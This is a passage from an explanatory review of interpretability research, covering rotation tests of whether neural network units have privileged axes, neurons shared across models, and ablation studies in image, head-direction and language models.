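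Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks, because two networks may store the same features in different overlapping arrangements of units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that this lowers unit-matching scores, and that the scores rise sharply when the comparison uses sparse autoencoder features instead of units. Poor matching between units is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent different things.

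### Twelve language models

The largest rotation test in language models so far found that the units' own axes are privileged, but only slightly. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied the residual stream, a running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, in 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Privileged axes are less expected there than in units directly after a nonlinearity, because the models don't apply a function like the ReLU to each residual-stream unit separately.

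They compared each model with a target, which could be another model's units, brain activity or a labelled feature of language:

1. On training examples, they paired each target variable with the one unit whose activation correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively.
2. On new examples, they measured the correlation for the same pairs, reversing the sign if it had been negative in training.
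3. They averaged these correlations over the target variables, which gives the matching score.
4. They rotated the model's activations with ten random orthogonal matrices and repeated the process. They also tried partial rotations, which turn the axes only some of the way.
5. They searched for the rotation that gave the highest score, as an estimate of the best possible match.

When the target was another model, the average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with random ones. These correlations correspond to about 7% and 6% of the variance, so replacing single units with random combinations of units lowers the score only slightly. But native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models, and the score fell steadily as the axes rotated away from them.

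The brain data came from two experiments in which people read 627 sentences in a scanner. Rotation reduced the match between single units and small regions of the language network from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the more reliable regions that de Varda and colleagues selected, responses correlated only about 0.09 and 0.13 between sessions.

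The labelled features ranged from grammar to emotional meaning:

| Feature | Native minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct or incorrect category for an object | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of sensory qualities, such as sound or smell | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
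| Ratings of emotional qualities, such as pleasantness | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column again reflects the gap between single units and population decoding. For one feature, the best rotation turns an axis to the direction that a linear decoder would use. The difference between the native score and the best score is therefore the gap between the best single unit and the whole layer, expressed as a correlation. On every target, all 12 models scored much higher with the best rotation than with native axes, although the difference was smaller for the brain data.

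De Varda and colleagues also fitted one rotation to all 16 language tasks at once (12 kinds of grammatical contrast and the other four features). It scored within 0.015 of the rotations fitted to each task separately. So at least approximately, one set of axes gives each of these features its own unit, but the models' own units are far from it. The researchers call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor lined up with the features.

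Some positions in a text, such as the first word, have activations far larger than the rest, which may create an artefact. De Varda and colleagues left those positions out because they had inflated the results.

### Sparser readouts and growth during training

Native axes also make a decoder's weights more uneven. De Varda and colleagues trained decoders for the language features and measured the excess kurtosis of their weights, which is high if a few weights are much larger than the rest:

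excess kurtosis = (average fourth power of the weights) / (average square)² − 3,

for weights that average zero. If four of 128 weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1 and the others are zero, it is 128/4 − 3 = 29. A random rotation spreads the weights into roughly a bell curve, for which the value is about zero. In all 12 models, the kurtosis was higher with native axes than with random rotations.

This suggests that a decoder can rely more heavily on a few native units than on a few rotated ones, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the features that way. De Varda and colleagues also rescaled each unit before fitting the decoders, so the native and rotated decoders may not be exactly equivalent.

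Researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at 29 points during training and in five sizes, to find out when the axes become privileged. The gap between native and random scores averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It grew most after about step 30,000 of 143,000. The architecture may therefore contribute a little, but most of the effect is learned.

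The cause is uncertain. One candidate is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so does not treat all axes alike. The model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), unlike the residual stream, apply a nonlinearity to each unit. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead a few MLP units to supply most of the input to one residual-stream unit, which would then take on their tuning. They did not test this.

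### Vision networks and the cortex

The axes of vision and hearing systems seem to matter more. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to brain recordings and convolutional networks. They found that the axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons, shorten the wiring to later stages and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

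de Varda and colleagues compare their results with the full study that Khosla's group published in 2026. In sensory cortex and in convolutional networks, the native axes came much closer to the best possible match than they did in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may need the same units for grammar, word meaning and reasoning, which would push its code further from one feature per unit.

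The choice of units could also explain part of the difference. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that a hard task has few good solutions, so networks trained on it converge even on the same axes. As de Varda and colleagues point out, this argument applies to units with their own nonlinearity, such as those in a language model's MLPs, but not to the units of the residual stream. Running the same rotation test on the MLP units of the 12 language models would help separate the effect of language from the effect of the choice of units.

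The vision results are the more relevant precedent for the arrow networks, which are convolutional and use ReLUs. These results make it less likely that the units' axes in Conv5 and Conv6 are arbitrary in general, though the axes could still be arbitrary for target direction.

### Units that recur across models

A small share of units can be clearly tuned while most are mixed. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta Neurons", MLP units that respond alike in independently trained models. They ran the same text or images through two models and kept a pair of units only if each was the other's closest match, based on how well their activations correlated. The language models had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and the vision models 80 million to 5 billion.

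The number of shared units grew in proportion to x^α, where x is the total number of units and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the total number of units gives 1.4 to 1.6 times as many shared units, so their share of the total falls to between 71% and 81% of what it was. With 50 times as many units, there would be 7 to 15 times as many shared units, and their share would fall to between 14% and 31% of what it was.

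The matching method alone does not produce this pattern. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow regularly with size. When Dravid and colleagues scrambled the order of one model's activations, so that they compared responses to different inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

Shared units also became more selective in larger models. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each unit's output favours a small set of words. This preference grew with model size for shared units but stayed close to zero for the others. In vision models, they used another AI model to judge whether the 20 images that most activated a unit had a single visual feature in common. In larger models, this was true more often for shared units and less often for the others.

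They explain both trends with a simple model of superposition. Features are ranked by importance, and the feature of rank r has importance w_r proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network divides a limited amount of isolation among them, where s_r measures how cleanly a single unit captures feature r:

maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN.

N is the number of units and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that a little isolation helps a badly mixed feature more than it helps one that is already clean. The solution takes four steps:

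1. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every isolated feature, so w_r/(1 + s_r) is constant.
2. It follows that 1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β, up to a rank r₀ beyond which features get no isolation at all.
3. Adding up s_r over the isolated features gives a total that grows roughly in proportion to r₀^β.
4. The total available is proportional to N, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

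The number of features isolated well enough to match across models grows at the same rate. Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Doubling N also doubles 1 + s_r for every feature that is already isolated, which is why shared units become cleaner. Since β could have any value above 1, the model would fit any exponent below 1, so the growing difference in selectivity is a better test of the model.

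An average over units can also mislead when models differ in size. A larger model can have more selective units but less information per unit on average, because the number of mixed units grows faster.

### Reading neurons or learned directions

If the unit axes were arbitrary, there would be no point in looking for the meaning of single units, and it would be better to learn useful directions from the data. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compared the two approaches with human participants. For each of 80 units from ResNet50, an image network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the unit most. They used the CRAFT method to express the layer's activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns, then chose the pattern that was most often the strongest across those images.

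Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images shared the visual elements of the strongly activating ones. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 393. In all three, people did better with the learned directions than with the units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. It remained when the researchers tried to match the kinds of object in the two sets of images, which made it harder to solve the task by noticing, for example, that only one set contained monkeys.

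The task measures how alike a set of images looks to people, which the researchers call a loose proxy for interpretability. The comparison also didn't include random directions, so it can't show whether units are better than arbitrary axes. Its result is compatible with that of de Varda and colleagues, who found that native units fell between random directions and the best ones.

The study also concluded that the network relied more on the learned directions than on single units, because setting a direction to zero usually lowered the network's score for its chosen category more than silencing a unit did. But a learned direction can involve many units, so removing one may simply change the activations more.

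Later evidence is more favourable to some neurons. Dravid and colleagues used a single shared unit in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. The unit reached 0.98 out of 1 on the F1 score, which combines the share of selected samples that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript samples that are selected. Another unit that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection. This was a single, carefully chosen example, but it shows that the result can depend heavily on which neuron we read.

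De Varda and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in support of reading MLP neurons directly. One found that circuits traced through these neurons are as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. But almost all of the best units failed Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair check, described earlier, while transcoder features usually passed it.

It is reasonable to compare three scores for each feature on new inputs: the best native unit, the best unit after random rotations, and a learned direction. If the native unit does about as well as the learned direction, we can read the feature from that unit alone. If it does no better than the rotated units, there is little value in labeling it with the feature. When its score falls between the two, as in the residual streams of language models, the unit can help locate the feature, but reading the feature accurately takes a direction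 that combines many units.

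## Testing whether the network uses the tuned units

Even if we can read a feature accurately from one unit, the network may not use that unit. Suppose a unit in Conv5 of an arrow network switches on for every left-pointing target, but all its weights to the next layer are zero. The unit carries 0.81 bits about the target's direction and a decoder would rely on it heavily, yet the network would respond identically without it. A unit that later layers do use can also be unnecessary if other units carry the same signal.

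Single-unit information and population decoding cannot show whether the network uses its tuned units, because both are calculated from one layer's activations and leave out everything that happens after that layer. The link between subspace alignment and errors in the arrow networks is only a correlation. Ablation is a more direct test, in which researchers silence chosen units, run the rest of the network and see what goes wrong. De Varda and colleagues describe ablation as the standard causal test in research on single neurons in language models.

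### Removing units from an arrow network

For Conv5, the test would go as follows:

1. Rank the channels by how much information they carry about target direction, using one set of images.
2. Choose the k highest-ranked channels, the k lowest-ranked active channels and many random sets of k channels.
3. Silence one set at a time by holding each channel's entire map at a fixed value, and run the later layers on new images.
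4. Take the response with the highest drift rate as the network's answer, and count the errors for each target direction separately.
5. Train a new decoder on the remaining channels.
6. Repeat with larger values of k.

Errors are counted by direction because, under a simple tuned code, removing the "left" units should mostly harm responses to left-pointing targets. If accuracy is close to its ceiling, smaller effects will still be visible in the gap between the correct drift rate and the next highest. The new decoder shows whether the information was still available in the layer after the channels were removed.

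The table gives the expected accuracy for hypothetical layers of 256 units and a feature with two values. Weak units have a d′ of 0.2 and vary independently. The later layers combine the units they use with fixed weights that are optimal for the intact layer. Removed units stay at their average activation.

| Layer | Intact network | Best 4 removed | Best 64 removed | Random 64 removed | New decoder without the best 4 |
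|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 perfect detectors, 252 unrelated units | 100% | 50% | 50% | over 99% | 50% |
| 64 copies of a perfect detector, 192 unrelated units | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 weak units | 94.5% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| 1 perfect unit, rotated over all 256 | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 4 perfect detectors that the network ignores, 252 weak units that it reads | 94.4% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
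| 4 perfect detectors that the network reads, 252 weak units that it ignores | 100% | 50% | 50% | over 99% | 94.4% |

The last two layers contain the same information and would give identical results on every test in the earlier sections. Only ablation shows that one network depends on the detectors and the other doesn't. In the last layer, the new decoder still scores 94.4% after the network has dropped to chance, so a decoder's success after a removal does not mean that the network can still do the task. Ablation is less useful for telling weak tuned units from a rotated code, because in both of those layers it makes no difference which 64 units we remove.

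Removing low-ranked units tests whether the ranking missed any important ones, such as the second unit of the noise-cancelling pair described earlier. Removing that unit would lower accuracy from 100% to 54%.

### How ablation can mislead

Redundancy can make important units look useless. In the layer with 64 copies, removing up to 63 of them has no effect, so a researcher who tested units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing increasingly large groups avoids this mistake if the groups eventually include all the copies.

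Setting a unit to an unusual activation can instead cause errors about direction even when the unit carries no information about it. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 5 and 7 and has nothing to do with the arrow. Setting it to zero changes each later unit's input by about six times the connecting weight on every image. This could silence a later unit that gets its signal about the arrow from elsewhere, and the network would then make errors about direction. Holding the unit at its average of 6 would change the input much less.

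Setting units to their average is not always safer than setting them to zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average in networks that classify small photographs. One possible reason is that zero is a common value after a ReLU, while the average may be rare. For example, a unit that outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never outputs.

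A third option is to replace the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen image. Each value is then normal for that unit, although the combination of values across units may not be. If all three methods rank the units in the same order, the ranking probably doesn't depend on unusual activations.

### Units with several peaks in a head-direction network

In one recent study, the less informative units mattered more. Cai, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to track which way an animal's head is facing. For the first ten time steps, the network receives the sine and cosine of the starting direction. After that, it receives only the turning speed, positive for one way and negative for the other, and has to add up the turns. It outputs the sine and cosine of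 the current direction.

They trained it on 500 trials of 500 steps each, with each step standing for 25 milliseconds. They then simulated 200,000 steps, about 80 minutes, and plotted each unit's average activity against head direction. After excluding 12 units with very low activity and unstable tuning, they found two types among the remaining 88:

| | Single-peaked | Multi-peaked |
|---|---|---|
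| Number of units | 77 (87.5%) | 11 (12.5%) |
| Information about direction | higher | lower |
| Average width of a peak | 123 degrees | 74 degrees |
| Decoding of direction from the group (correlation) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Decoding of turning speed from the group (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The decoders were small nonlinear networks, trained separately on each group. The correlations are averages over 50 simulated sessions.

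Cai and colleagues tested whether the network used the chosen units by setting the units' internal states to zero after every time step and measuring the squared error of the network's two outputs. Removing multi-peaked units raised the error significantly more than removing the same number of single-peaked units. A researcher who ranked the units by information about direction and studied only the highest-ranked ones would have missed the units whose removal raised the error most.

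The information score needs some care, because it differs from the binned measure used for the arrow networks. It is

I = Σ pᵢ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ / r),

where pᵢ is the share of time spent facing direction i, rᵢ is the unit's average activity for that direction and r is its overall average. Halving all of a unit's activity halves its score, even though its tuning curve keeps the same shape. Two single-peaked units with exceptionally low activity scored as low as the multi-peaked ones for this reason. But Cai and colleagues found the same two groups after dividing each score by the unit's average activity, so differences in activity do not explain the split.

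The ablation result has at least two explanations besides a distributed code for direction. The first is that the single-peaked units, as a group, may matter just as much as the multi-peaked units but have more backups. Removing 11 single-peaked units leaves 66 others with broad, overlapping peaks, while removing all 11 multi-peaked units would leave none.

Second, the network can work out the current direction only by keeping track of turns, and the multi-peaked units are better at representing turning speed. Without them, the network might still store direction well but update it badly, and small errors could add up over hundreds of steps. Cai and colleagues' decoding results fit this explanation. When they replaced some of the units in small single-peaked groups with multi-peaked ones, the correlation for turning speed rose by 0.22 on average, while the correlation for direction fell by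 only 0.008.

Setting the turning speed to zero after an ablation would help separate storage from updating. The intact network holds its direction steady at zero speed. If the network without multi-peaked units did too, the ablation would have mainly damaged updating.

### The dispute over class-selective units

The question of whether well-tuned units matter more had already caused a dispute among researchers who study image networks. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image, such as cats, with the index

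selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8.

They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance dropped. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

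Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information in place of selectivity and got similar results. Single-unit information, the quantity that Jaffe and colleagues averaged, was therefore a poor guide to how much these networks relied on a unit. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, moved the two measures in opposite directions, making units less selective but more informative.

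Morcos and colleagues also linked a network's tolerance of ablation to its generalisation, meaning its performance on new images. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels when units were removed at random. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead researchers.

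Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points.

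Many other units had effects like the bed unit's. For more than half of the units in the network's fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal reduced overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the drop in the worst-affected class well. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

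Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes will turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations, removing one rotated axis at a time and rotating the result back. Accuracy on the worst-affected class fell less than when they removed real units, so the damage was specific to the units' own axes.

When Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout on the fifth layer, removing a single unit reduced accuracy on any one class much less than it had without dropout, and fewer units matched a recognisable visual concept. How much a network relies on particular units therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

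*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues later confirmed the original finding for single units, but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed many units together. Redundancy could explain the difference. The type of feature may also matter, since Ukita found that removing units strongly tuned to edge orientation did more harm than removing weakly tuned ones.

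Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether it could have learned to work without selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to be important in the first few passes through the training data. These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a network may depend on its bedroom unit even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one.

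### Removing place-like and direction-like units

Researchers sometimes remove units only from a decoder, which doesn't test whether the network itself uses them. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, did this with networks that recognise objects in photographs, including VGG-16. They placed a simulated camera at 289 positions in a virtual room and took 24 views at each, 15 degrees apart. They trained linear decoders to estimate the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall.

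The decoders did much better than chance at positions they had not been trained on, even when trained on only 30% of positions. They also did better than chance on networks with random weights. Many units met the criteria neuroscientists use to identify place cells (which fire in particular locations), head-direction cells and border cells (which fire near walls) in animals' brains. Most units combined several kinds of tuning.

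Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how well they fitted each type, excluded the best-fitting ones and trained new decoders on the rest. Decoding hardly got worse even when they excluded a large proportion of the top-ranked units, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest decoder weights impaired decoding more, but did not eliminate it.

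The spatial information is clearly not confined to the units with the most recognisable tuning. The network could still use a tuned code, because so many units were tuned to some degree that plenty remained after each exclusion. The untrained networks support a stronger argument. If units in a random network can pass the test for a place cell, passing it is weak evidence that a unit has a special role in navigation. Luo and colleagues present their networks as this kind of baseline, not as a model of the brain.

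The experiment in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* can't show whether a network uses place-like units to navigate, because none of the networks it tested navigates. One reviewer made this objection in a report that *eLife* published with the paper. The reviewer found it unsurprising that a decoder can read position from many weakly tuned units, and wrote that supporting the paper's claim would require removing the tuned units from a network while it performs spatial tasks. The journal's editors called the findings important but the evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

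### Circuits of single neurons in language models

In language models, researchers have used ablation to look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Many build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders because they assume that single neurons are too mixed to be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

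Their main test was whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, and followed these steps for each:

1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron.
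3. Put the neurons with the largest estimated effects in the circuit.
4. On 40 new pairs, hold every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measure the model's preference for the correct verb.
5. Do the reverse, holding the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the others alone.

Let m be the preference for the correct verb, measured as the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The faithfulness of a circuit is

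(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_circuit comes from step 4, m_full from the intact model and m_none from the model with all the neurons held at their averages. If these are 3.7, 4 and 1, the faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula with the result of step 5. The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that the circuit is enough by itself and that nothing outside it can take its place.

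About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many features. Earlier studies had found neurons less suitable partly because those studies used the MLP's outputs, which mix the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times as large. This fits the argument that axes are more likely to be privileged where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Neuron circuits were also larger when effects were estimated with an older method, so 200 is an upper limit on how many neurons the task needs.

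Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. They chose the strength of each change from a range of −4 to 4 times the neurons' normal activation, so some of these effects may depend on activations that never occur in ordinary use.

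A gentler test on a single neuron avoids most of this problem. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

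This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron, but not that the neuron stores the answer. The same neuron affects questions about many states, so it can't be what identifies Austin as the capital of Texas. It seems to control whether the model gives a capital at all. Ablating a neuron can therefore show where a step in a computation happens without showing where the information used in that step is stored.

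The agreement circuits leave a similar gap. Arora and colleagues silenced only MLP neurons in this comparison, so the attention heads and the residual stream could still carry the subject's number from one word to the next. The 200 neurons are also spread over many layers and word positions, and some may help to choose the verb rather than represent the subject. A small circuit also doesn't have to be a simple tuned code. Two hundred neurons are few compared with 459,000, but they are enough to hold a code in which no single neuron reliably indicates whether the subject is singular or plural.
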